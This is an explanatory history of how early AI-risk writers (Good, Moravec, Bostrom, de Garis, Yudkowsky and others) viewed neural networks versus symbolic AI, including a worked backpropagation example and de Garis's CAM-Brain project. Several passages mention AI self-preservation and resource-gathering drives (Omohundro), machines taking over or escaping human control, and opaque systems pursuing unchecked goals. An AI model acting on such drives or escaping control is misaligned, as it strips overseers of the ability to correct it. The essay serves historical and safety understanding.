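# Early AI-risk thinkers' views of neural networks, and how those views changed

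## Neural networks, symbolic AI and the people who worried about AI before 2012

Between the 1960s and about 2012, a few people wrote about the dangers of machines more intelligent than humans. They asked whether such machines would come, how fast, and whether anyone could control them. They disagreed about how engineers would build them. The best-known of these writers, the American Eliezer Yudkowsky, planned for a machine that programmers would design by hand and understand. A minority, from the British mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the New Zealand computer scientist Shane Legg in the 2000s, expected a machine that learns, somewhat as a brain does.

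Since about 2012 the dominant method in AI has been the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, are set by training rather than by a programmer. The chatbots of the 2020s are neural networks. The minority's guess about method has therefore done better so far, but people still argue about how much the majority got wrong and how far the majority's worries about AI depended on those mistakes. The argument is hard to follow without knowing how the two kinds of program work.

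### Symbolic AI

Symbolic AI is AI that manipulates explicit symbols by written rules. Its critics and some of its friends also call it GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". A rule in a medical program might look like this:

```
IF the patient has a fever
THEN search for an infection
```

In a rule-based program, people write the rules and other people can read them. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, decides when to apply each rule. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, gives the example of MYCIN, which used 600 such rules to diagnose infectious blood diseases. If such a program gives strange advice, its makers can look for the rule responsible, and if it has no advice for a patient, they can write another rule.

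Building a program out of explicit rules works less well than it sounds. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of symbolic AI, observed in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990) that adding rules usually goes fine at first, but that past the stage of toy problems each new rule becomes more likely to interact with the others in unexpected ways. A rule also fires only when its condition matches exactly, which rarely happens in everyday situations. So a program made of 600 legible rules is not quite legible as a whole, although it is a good deal more legible than the systems described next.

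### A neural network on paper

Here is a network for the same medical question, small enough to compute by hand. Its two inputs are the patient's temperature, in degrees above normal, and whether the patient has a cough (1 if so, 0 if not). Each input feeds both of two middle units, A and B, called hidden units. A and B feed a single output, a score that should be 1 for a patient with an infection and 0 for a patient without. The network therefore has six connections, each with its own weight.

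A hidden unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The function used here leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In their review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) call it the most popular nonlinear function. Without a nonlinear function between layers, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The output unit in this example only adds, to keep the arithmetic short.

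Now a patient comes in with a temperature two degrees above normal, a cough and an infection, so the right answer is 1. The starting weights, shown in the table below, are arbitrary. Unit A computes 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. Unit B computes 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. The output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4, which is too low by 0.6.

Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to an error, so that all the weights can change to reduce it. If the error is half the square of the gap between the output and the right answer, it is 0.18 here. The slope of the error with respect to the output is the output minus the right answer, 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Backpropagation then works back from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope with respect to each weight.

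- The weight from A to the output multiplies A's value, 0.6, so its slope is −0.6 × 0.6 = −0.36. For the weight from B the slope is −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24.
- A itself acts on the output through a weight of 0.5, so the slope for A is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3. For B it is −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. (Both hidden sums are positive, so the nonlinear function passes these through unchanged. For a unit stuck at zero the slope would be zero, and the weights leading into it would not move.)
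- Each weight going into A or B gets that unit's slope times its own input, which is 2 for temperature and 1 for cough.

If the slope is negative, raising the weight would lower the error. Each weight therefore moves in the opposite direction to its slope, by a small fraction of the slope's size (here, a tenth).

| Weight | Before | Slope | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| temperature → A | 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.56 |
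| cough → A | −0.4 | −0.30 | −0.37 |
| temperature → B | 0.1 | −0.30 | 0.13 |
| cough → B | 0.2 | −0.15 | 0.215 |
| A → output | 0.5 | −0.36 | 0.536 |
| B → output | 0.25 | −0.24 | 0.274 |

When the network processes the same patient again, it outputs 0.53 instead of 0.4, and the error drops from 0.18 to about 0.11. Training repeats this many times with other examples, usually averaging the slopes over a small batch before each adjustment. Deep learning uses the same procedure with many layers of hidden units.

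### Why the result is hard to read

No single weight in the small network shows how a cough affects the score. For a patient two degrees above normal, a cough lowers the score from 0.67 to 0.53. For a patient with a normal temperature, it raises the score from 0 to 0.06, because unit A drops to zero and only unit B passes the cough on. Nobody wrote either of these rules. The rule for feverish patients makes no medical sense, and training on more patients would presumably remove it, but finding it required tracing the cough through both hidden units and checking which were active.

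The example above has six weights, whereas the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest in 2012 had 60 million, in 650,000 units. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012, reprinted 2017) reports that training went through 1.2 million labelled photographs about 90 times, with an adjustment after every 128 images, or some 840,000 rounds of the step above. A few parts of the trained network could be interpreted. The first layer had become detectors for edges and blobs of colour. Because the network ran on two graphics cards with limited traffic between them, one card's detectors came out mostly colour-blind and the other's mostly colour-specific in every run. The researchers had not specified this division and discovered it by examining the detectors after training.

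A system is opaque when its makers cannot tell why it gives the outputs it does. In 1990, Minsky described a "Problem of Opacity" and ranked it as the most serious limitation of neural networks, because what a network learns is stored in numerical coefficients that nothing outside the network can access. He thought symbolic programs could be opaque too, since a logical formula can grow into a large collection of terms that mean nothing individually. His complaint, which had little to do with danger, was that a system unable to turn its knowledge into distinct, reusable concepts would find it harder and harder to learn.

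### Where the field stood, 1969 to 2012

In 1969 Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a simplified network with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of two statements is true). Funding for networks dried up soon afterwards, and symbolic AI dominated the field. Connectionism, the view that intelligence is best explained or built with networks of simple units, came back in the 1980s, when several groups showed that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. By the late 1990s, according to LeCun and colleagues, who were among those still working on networks, most machine-learning researchers had dropped them again because they believed training would get stuck in poor solutions. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a former Princeton student recalls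 a 2008 AI course that left him thinking of neural networks as a backwater. In the citation counts that Cardon and colleagues collected, however, connectionist work overtakes symbolic work from the mid-1990s and stays ahead. Both accounts can be true, because the citation search covers every science and so probably includes many engineers and chemists who used small networks as a statistical tool and had no interest in building minds. Interest in deep networks revived around 2006, speech recognition became their first big application from 2009, and in the 2012 contest the Toronto entry had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two.

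Before 2012, respected researchers doubted neural networks and thought a machine's makers ought to understand how it works. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall, in a preface to the reprint, that the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to *design* a vision system. Most researchers in the field assumed that such a system needed careful design by hand. A French vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues similarly recalled that the people who lost in 2012 believed you should be able to explain why you had built each piece as you had, and that somebody with a big black box then beat them by ten points.

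### The writers

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In 1965 he described what he called an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than humans at all intellectual work, including machine design, designs a better machine, which designs a still better one, and so on.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) and later work that robots would match and then replace humans. He welcomed this more than he feared it. He based his predicted dates on the computing power of the brain.

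Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher, spent the 1990s in Japan trying to evolve large neural networks in hardware, while warning that the kind of machines he hoped to build could lead to a war that killed billions.

Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979 and is self-taught, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He first wanted to build a seed AI, an initial program that could understand and rewrite its own code. As he came to see the danger, his goal became a Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to have beneficial goals and to keep them as it improves itself.

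Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence from the late 1990s and founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) presented these ideas to a general audience.

Bill Hibbard, who wrote scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in the early 2000s that intelligent machines should *learn* to value human happiness. He got into a long quarrel with Yudkowsky over the idea.

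Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a background in machine learning, argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that a machine with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources, even if its makers didn't intend it to.

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on how to define intelligence mathematically. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

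These people formed a tiny circle. Good and Moravec were forerunners whom the others read. Most of the rest met on mailing lists such as the Extropians' list and SL4, and later on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, where they argued in front of a few hundred regulars. For most of the 2000s the Singularity Institute, with a handful of staff, was the only organisation that existed mainly to work on the problem. The Oxford institute treated AI as one hazard among several. Much of the record consists of emails and blog posts written quickly in the middle of a dispute, sometimes by very young people, and several of the writers later changed their minds. A remark about neural networks on SL4 in 2002 is therefore evidence of what its writer thought at the time, which may not have been a settled view.

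### Four claims about neural networks

When one of these writers was rude about neural networks, which happened often, the rudeness could rest on any of four different claims.

1. Neural networks will not reach general intelligence, whatever their size.
2. They will not get there *soon*.
3. Nobody can make them safe, even if they do get there.
4. The arguments that people offer in their favour are bad.

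Minsky came close to claiming that there is a limit to what neural networks can do. He expected uniform networks without internal structure to start failing at larger scales, but he granted that the scale might be large enough for every practical purpose, and he wanted to combine networks with symbolic programs anyway. The claim that neural networks would take a long time to work well is far easier to defend. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that the networks of the 1980s disappointed because they needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had. In 1990, someone who correctly predicted that deep networks would not recognise ordinary photographs for another fifteen years would have sounded much like someone who wrongly concluded from the same disappointing results that such networks were too difficult to train.

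The claim about safety, like Minsky's criticism, starts from the opacity of neural networks. Minsky feared that a network nobody could understand would stop improving, whereas the risk writers feared that it would keep improving while nobody could check what goals it was pursuing. The success of neural networks therefore doesn't refute their concern. If anything, it makes the concern more pressing, because an opaque system that never becomes intelligent can do only limited harm.

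In the 1980s and afterwards, enthusiasts often argued that neural networks must be the way to build a mind because symbolic AI had failed, or because the brain is a network. Neither inference is valid, as Yudkowsky argued in several essays in 2007 and 2008. The enthusiasts turned out to have picked the method that worked, but that does not make their inferences valid. Bad arguments can have true conclusions, however, so a critic who took the weakness of these arguments as evidence that neural networks would fail was also wrong. Whether Yudkowsky was such a critic depends on which of the four claims he was making in a given passage.

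## 1965 to 1998: forecasters who expected superhuman machines to resemble brains

The earliest detailed forecasts of superhuman machines relied on learning rather than on a programmer writing out the machine's mind rule by rule. I. J. Good expected a huge, partly random neural network that a human teacher would educate somewhat like a child. In the 1990s Hans Moravec and Nick Bostrom used the brain to estimate how much computing power a mind needs, and they expected learning to supply most of the software that nobody knew how to write.

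### Good's partly random machine

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) set out an early version of his ideas, which he had presented at IBM the previous December. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had devised the perceptron, a simple learning network. Good had reservations because Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems and had not properly reported his experiments. The first contribution Good credited him with was choosing a good name, which had brought publicity and a $100,000 grant. Good still liked the project. Most researchers were trying to analyse intelligent activities and then program them, but he pointed out that it might be possible to copy the brain's structure "without understanding it".

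He also argued for wiring the units partly at random, because a large enough random network will contain every smaller network anyone will need, whereas a planned layout may leave out one that is needed. He added that randomness "may solve some problems of design by simply evading them".

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) used "ultraintelligent" for a machine clever enough to set off an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote Good often omit this condition. A 2023 New Statesman article ends its quotation just before it.

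The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied, without giving a reason for the figure, that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Much of the rest of Good's paper, some fifty pages, is about memory, meaning and neural circuits. Good wrote that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, all able to work at once. Electronic parts might run a million times faster than neurons, but a machine doing one thing at a time would probably still fall behind. He therefore assumed an "ultraparallel" machine containing an artificial neural net. He suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons tuned to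 nearly the same frequency would be connected, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning. He wasn't certain about any of this, and thought reliable components might make so much parallelism unnecessary. He also wanted an ordinary computer attached for the more formal operations.

Good's theory of how the net would think started from the work of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that excite one another and stay active together for up to half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more densely connected groups inside each assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies, the current assembly and sensory input together determine which assembly becomes active next.

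Good gave the example of a man reciting the digits of pi from memory. The digit after 415926 is 5. The assembly for 6 is not enough to determine this, because other digits follow 6 elsewhere in the sequence, but the fading subassemblies of 4, 1, 5, 9 and 2 narrow it down. Shared subassemblies also associate one idea with another. Someone who has only connected "bus" with "fare" can see that "ferry" goes with "fare" too, and Good supposed that the brain does this by forming a new assembly, for "vehicle", from a clump of related ones. He wrote that one of the most vital problems in designing the machine was making sure it would form such assemblies.

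Each connection in the machine would have a small number of possible strengths. A connection that helped an artificial neuron fire would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that went unused for a while would have a small chance of moving down. Rewards and punishments from the teacher would guide this process, which had no equivalent of backpropagation.

Good thought a neural net would spare the designers much work because it might learn meanings as a child does. To give the machine a formal language in which every statement had one standard form, they would first have to solve all the problems of meaning. He also thought builders could trade money and complexity for ingenuity. A well-designed machine with a billion components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and so might a much more carelessly designed one with ten thousand times as many. He had no experimental evidence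 for this guess, but it comes closer to the later history of deep learning than anything else in the paper. He did not think size could replace design entirely. Hebb's original theory, for example, had no inhibitory connections, and without them a single cell assembly would have spread over the whole cortex.

The date he gave was wrong. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

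### From the retina to the whole brain

Good had little evidence when he guessed how many components a mind needs. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, tried to calculate the figure. He began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and his own field, robot vision, had programs that did a similar job.

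The retina sends the brain about a million signals, each indicating an edge or some movement in one patch of the image, and it seems to process about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. The retina's work is therefore worth

100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 images = 1 billion instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

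Multiplying by size is the weakest step in the estimate. By Moravec's figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given 1 million MIPS, and the largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million. The estimate also assumes that programs as efficient as the vision programs can replace the rest of the brain. It works out to about 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one, but he had in mind programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does as a whole.

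Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, so matching Deep Blue would take about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, but no independent evidence supports that fraction. People also don't play by searching enormous numbers of moves, as Deep Blue did, so its computing power is a poor measure of how much computation Kasparov's brain performed.

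Moravec expected home computers to reach the required power before 2030. He expected supercomputers to reach it much sooner, but doubted that anyone would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do the work of one person.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second as the lower end of his range. For the upper end he counted every signal in the brain. It has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons), which carry about 100 signals a second of perhaps 5 bits each. This gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down to 10¹⁷, a thousand times Moravec's figure. Because computing power was doubling every 12 to 18 months, the thousandfold difference had a limited effect on his forecast. He expected the best supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper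 one between 2015 and 2024. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines of the same power.

Both men used these numbers to explain why AI had disappointed people. Moravec estimated that the computer power available to AI programs stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, barely matching an insect's. If so, the failures of those decades were weak evidence about how AI would do on better machines. But this explanation applies to hand-written programs as well as neural networks, so it does not favour either.

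In an October 2005 postscript to his forecast, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 260 trillion operations per second, well past Moravec's figure, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he added that he had only meant to outline the case *for* superintelligence by 2033, and that, all things considered, he put the probability below 50%. By then Shane Legg was also making forecasts from computing power, with more confidence.

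### Learning instead of programming

Moravec based his case for machine learning on experience with large programs. He wrote that on computers running 1 million instructions per second (MIPS), carefully hand-written code gave the best results. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against many hypotheses. This involved so many adjustable numbers that learning programs set them better than "overburdened programmers" did. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but by the late 1990s the best ones learned everything from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

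Sphinx II stored what it learned in statistical tables, not in a neural network. Moravec expected progress to come from learning and computing power in general, and he was as impressed by Deep Blue, which its makers had tuned with the help of grandmasters, as by any system trained on data. He also expected manufacturers to train robot software on large computers at the factory, under careful human supervision, and then copy the results into many cheaper robots. Companies now train and distribute neural networks in roughly this way.

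Bostrom was more specific about the brain. His proposal required a few learning rules like the brain's, a suitable initial structure and a rich supply of sensory data, which cameras and microphones could already provide. He thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, and that neuroscientists were not far from identifying them. He preferred methods that needed less human input than CYC, a project whose staff had spent over a decade typing facts and rules of thumb into a large knowledge base. He thought CYC would hardly convince a sceptic.

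The brain's initial structure worried Bostrom more. If each human ability depended on its own complicated inborn circuit, copying the brain would be hopelessly difficult. He argued that human abilities probably did not depend on such circuits. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom also thought the intellectual gap between humans and their ape-like ancestors had opened too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed knowledge into the new brain tissue. Moravec similarly argued that a genome of a few billion bits cannot specify the connections of 100 billion neurons one by one.

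These are good reasons to think that experience sets most of the brain's connections, but they don't show that the rest is simple. A few billion bits is several hundred megabytes, which could hold a lot of innate structure that nobody had discovered. Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough around 2012, but he called this a "wild guess".

### What the existence of brains proves

*When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a later article on Bostrom's website, states the underlying reasoning most plainly. Humans have human-level intelligence, so the software problem must have a solution, and one way to find it is to work out how the brain solves the problem and copy that.

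This is a strong argument against the claim that no network of simple units could ever be generally intelligent, but it assumes that a simplified artificial unit keeps whatever matters about a real neuron. Bostrom called that assumption a good bet, and dismissed as implausible the idea that thought depends on quantum effects in the brain's cells.

The brain's existence shows that some network, with the right wiring and connection strengths, is intelligent. In the 1990s, "neural network" usually meant a program of at most a few thousand units trained by backpropagation. The brain's existence does not show that backpropagation, or any other known method, would find the right strengths from the available data. It also doesn't rule out a hand-written program becoming intelligent first, or indicate when machines will be intelligent. Yudkowsky later attacked people who treated a loose resemblance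 to the brain as a reason to expect success.

Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks in his day, would lead to brain-like machines. He wrote that it was biologically unrealistic, that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed an exact error signal, which the real world seldom provides. He hoped for something closer to Hebb's theory, in which connections change without such a signal. In 2012, the year by which he had guessed the neuroscience would be ready, the Toronto network won its image-recognition contest with 650,000 units trained by backpropagation. His general expectation that progress would come from learning systems with less human input held up, but he was wrong about the method, since backpropagation did scale.

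### Danger and control

As early as 1959, Good wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. He also suspected that no mechanical brain would be very useful until it was close to some critical size, so that the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having many superb ones. He therefore thought it especially important to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. This safety argument for the conventional approach was about speed, and he did not claim that anyone would understand the conventional programs better.

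I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", by claiming that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of such a machine. He still allowed that the human race might become redundant, and he was unsure whether the machine's enormous value would be positive or negative. In a 1998 autobiographical fragment quoted by the New Statesman, he wrote in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He added, "He thinks we are lemmings." His fear was about competition between countries, and he did not connect it with the kind of machine they would build.

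Good had also expected to understand the network only in part, writing that its behaviour would be "partly explicable" by his theory of subassemblies. He wanted it to learn from rewards and to be docile, but he never asked how a teacher would check what aims it had acquired. He may have considered this an ordinary problem of upbringing, since he compared the machine's education to a child's.

Moravec came closest to describing the problem, but he drew a different lesson from it. He observed that the programmers of a complex machine can in principle explain it mechanically, but that this explanation becomes less useful as the running program fills its memory with more detail than they can grasp. He thought this was why people would come to see machines as having minds. He compared the progress of computers to a flood slowly covering the landscape of human abilities, and proposed that people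 build arks and take up a seafaring life.

Bostrom raised the question of control in a few sentences near the end of his 1998 paper. He called it "a contentious topic" whether "suitable programming" could guarantee that superintelligences would obey humans, or at least not harm them, and he expected people to build them with or without such a guarantee. He also argued that the software would come from learning rules and sensory experience, but he did not say how anyone would program obedience into a machine made that way. He did not discuss control at length until his 2014 book.

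## 1989 to 2002: Hugo de Garis builds evolved neural networks and warns against them

Unlike Good, Moravec and Bostrom, who predicted brain-like machines, Hugo de Garis tried to build an artificial brain. From 1993 he worked at ATR, a telecommunications research laboratory in Kyoto, on a machine that would evolve neural networks by the thousand. He had begun warning against such machines before he started, and he continued throughout.

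### Breeding networks instead of training them

For his doctorate in Brussels, de Garis used networks of at most 16 neurons, each connected to itself and to all the others. The largest networks therefore had 256 weights. He wrote each weight as eight bits, so a string of 2,048 bits described each one of these networks.

The method, a genetic algorithm, copies natural selection. De Garis (2001) explains in a draft of *The Artilect War*, which came out in 2005, that he started with 100 random bit strings and built the network that each one described. Each network moved the legs of a stick figure on a screen. He discarded the strings whose figures walked the shortest distance and copied the others, flipping a few bits at random or joining part of one string to part of another. After hundreds of rounds, the figure could walk.

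He then evolved separate networks for a simulated four-legged animal called Lizzy. Some made it walk straight, turn, peck at food or mate, and others detected signals and chose between behaviours. With about a dozen networks running, his computer became too slow. In 1992 an engineer told him about a kind of chip that a string of bits can rewire any number of times. De Garis realised that he could use the string as the genetic code and evolve networks at electronic speed. The next year he announced that he would build a brain with a billion artificial neurons by 2001. Most researchers were then using tens or hundreds, and he recalls that people laughed at him.

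### How CAM-Brain grew a circuit

He called the project CAM-Brain, after "cellular automata machine". A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a fixed set of states. At every tick of a clock each cell changes state according to a rule that depends on its own state and its neighbours'. De Garis wrote rules that made lines of cells lengthen, turn and branch like nerve fibres. The two-dimensional version, which he finished in 1994, took 11,000 rules, and the three-dimensional version took so many that no chip of the time could hold them. (In December 1995 he counted more than 140,000. His later accounts give about 60,000.)

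In 1996 a student, Felix Gers, devised a much simpler model, and the engineer Michael Korkin built hardware for it at his company Genobyte in Colorado. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, describe how the machine worked:

1. The genetic code is a string of about 100,000 bits. It describes a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, or roughly 14,000. Some of the bits decide which cells are neurons, and each cell also has six growth bits, one for each face.
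2. The circuit grows. Each neuron puts out an axon (an outgoing fibre) from a face whose bit is 1 and a dendrite (an incoming fibre) from a face whose bit is 0. The fibres spread from cell to cell, wherever the growth bits allow it, for several hundred ticks, until the cube is full.
3. The circuit runs. A one-bit signal travels along an axon until the axon meets a dendrite, then along the dendrite to a neuron, where it adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1. When the counter passes a threshold, usually 2, the neuron fires and the counter returns to zero.
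4. Another part of the machine compares the circuit's output with a target and gives it a score.
5. The machine discards low-scoring codes and copies high-scoring ones with random changes. With about 100 codes and several hundred generations, it grows and tests tens of thousands of circuits.
6. The best circuit goes into memory as a finished module, and the machine starts on the next one. Human "brain architects" decide how to join the modules, for instance by connecting the second output of module 3102 to the 134th input of module 63195.

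The machine would then run all the modules together, fast enough to control a robot the size of a kitten.

The genetic algorithm gets only one score for each circuit, whereas backpropagation gets a slope for every weight. Most random changes to a long code are harmful. De Garis told Jon Bashor of the Berkeley laboratory that perhaps one mutant in a hundred would be better than its parent, so he needed an extremely fast machine.

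The published results are modest. In one simulated test, the target was five alternating runs of zeros and ones, starting with zeros. The best evolved circuit got the pattern right but switched three steps late the first time and one step late each time after that. When the target was an irregular curve, the best circuit followed it fairly well for a limited time and then diverged from it.

### The numbers and their dates

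Nearly all the figures for CAM-Brain come from de Garis or from people reporting what he told them, and they changed every year or two. The table below draws on his *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), written in December 1995, and on the abstracts of two talks, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997) and *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, from around the start of 1999. Bashor's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* (1999) gives the same module and neuron counts as the second abstract. The last row comes from de Garis's article with Korkin and the draft of his book.

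| Date | Modules planned | Neurons | Cell updates per second | Time to evolve one module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1995 | tens of thousands | 1 billion by 2001 | 200 million, on a machine from MIT | about 50 seconds for four neurons (estimate) |
| 1997 | 10,000 | 1 billion by 2001 | over 120 billion, on Korkin's machine, then in design | under 1 second |
| about January 1999 | up to 32,000 | up to 40 million | 150 billion | about 1 second |
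| 2000–2001 | up to 64,000 | 75 million | 130 billion | about 1 second, or "a few seconds" |

De Garis's 1997 figures are inconsistent. He wrote that he expected to reach a billion neurons on time, but he was planning 10,000 modules of about 100 neurons each, or one million neurons. That December his website, quoted by Broderick (1997) in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, gave a schedule of tenfold increases about every two years, which would have produced ten million modules, and so a billion neurons, between 2003 and 2005.

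The 2000 figure of 75 million neurons was the capacity of the machine's memory, which had room for 64,000 modules of more than 1,000 neurons each, and nobody had filled it. The Toronto network of 2012 had less than a hundredth as many units, but its training adjusted all its weights together for a single task, whereas de Garis's modules would each have evolved separately.

His original estimate of how long a billion neurons would take to evolve was also too optimistic. He measured how long a network of four neurons took to evolve, with ten candidates over 100 generations, and scaled up. He calculated that a billion neurons would take 19 months on ten of the machines he expected to exist in 2001. This assumes that 1,000 trials are enough for a billion neurons because they were enough for four. He called his estimates lower bounds, but the extra time he had in mind was for human thought and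 for evolving the brain in stages.

### Why there was no brain

In 1995 de Garis reported that "virtually every neural net" he had tried to evolve had evolved successfully. In 2001, working with the real machine, he wrote that modules sometimes did not evolve as he wanted, or at all. He called the work "a black art" and said its practitioners had no theory for improving their results.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI himself, admired the machine. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, from about 2001, he wrote that the machine's main limitation was its scoring, which required someone to specify the exact output a module should give for each input. That is possible for a module that reports whether a line is moving up or down. Goertzel's counterexample was learning to deal with other minds, where there is often no exact right output.

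Even where people could write the targets down, they had to do so for 64,000 modules. De Garis and Korkin allowed an engineer half an hour to think up each module's function and how to score it, and concluded that the work would take 16 people two years. The machine took one second per module. They expected a brain of a million modules to require about 250 engineers.

Joining the modules was a harder problem, and in 2001 de Garis had not started on it. He called the brain's architecture "a huge task" that would take several years. His group planned to join ten modules, then hundreds, then thousands, but was still testing them one at a time. The robot kitten was a mechanical design at the time. De Garis had told Bashor that he would count himself successful if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour.

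Money problems ended the project before anyone could find out whether the modules would work together. In 2000 de Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the four machines for half a million dollars. According to his own account, which Broderick (2002) posted as *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Starlab did not pay in full, the machine's builder switched it off over the internet, and Starlab then went bankrupt in 2001. This is only his side of the dispute, and he had put $100,000 of his own money into Starlab. He had seen the machine running for about a month. He insisted that it evolved modules in a few seconds, and supposed that the machines still in laboratories were sitting unused.

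By then he was in Utah, working on quantum computing. He expected it to make genetic algorithms largely unnecessary because a quantum computer could test every possible code at once. This was too hopeful, because measuring a quantum computer returns only one result, and the known speed-up for a blind search only reduces N steps to about √N.

### The artilect war

De Garis was already writing warnings in 1989, when he was only beginning to breed neural networks. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written that May and published in 1990, he called connectionism a revolution that would let engineers build electronic brains within one or two human generations. He used "artilect", short for artificial intellect, to mean such a machine once it was far more intelligent than people. He compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about what splitting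 the atom would lead to, but wrote that an atomic bomb at least has the advantage of being "totally stupid".

He expected people to divide into Cosmists, who would want to build artilects as the next stage of evolution, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would want to stop them. In 1990 he could still imagine ways to avoid a conflict. A world government might ban artilects, or the Cosmists might build theirs on a distant planet, although the artilects might come back to Earth.

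By 2001 he expected a war in the second half of the century with billions of dead, which he called "gigadeath". He based this number on extending a graph of deaths in major wars since Napoleon, which is weak evidence for a forecast. He had a stronger argument for why nobody would stop building brain-like machines. Millions of people would earn their living from them, and neither the United States nor China could risk letting the other have better robot soldiers. He had tried to find a realistic way to avoid the war and had failed. He expected about one in ten people in his lecture audiences to side with the Cosmists, but when he asked, they usually split about evenly.

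De Garis (2001) wrote "I am part of the problem" in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*. In the book draft he described himself as publicly a Terran, because he was raising the alarm, and privately a Cosmist. He wanted to be remembered as the father of the artificial brain and was horrified that he might be remembered as the father of gigadeath.

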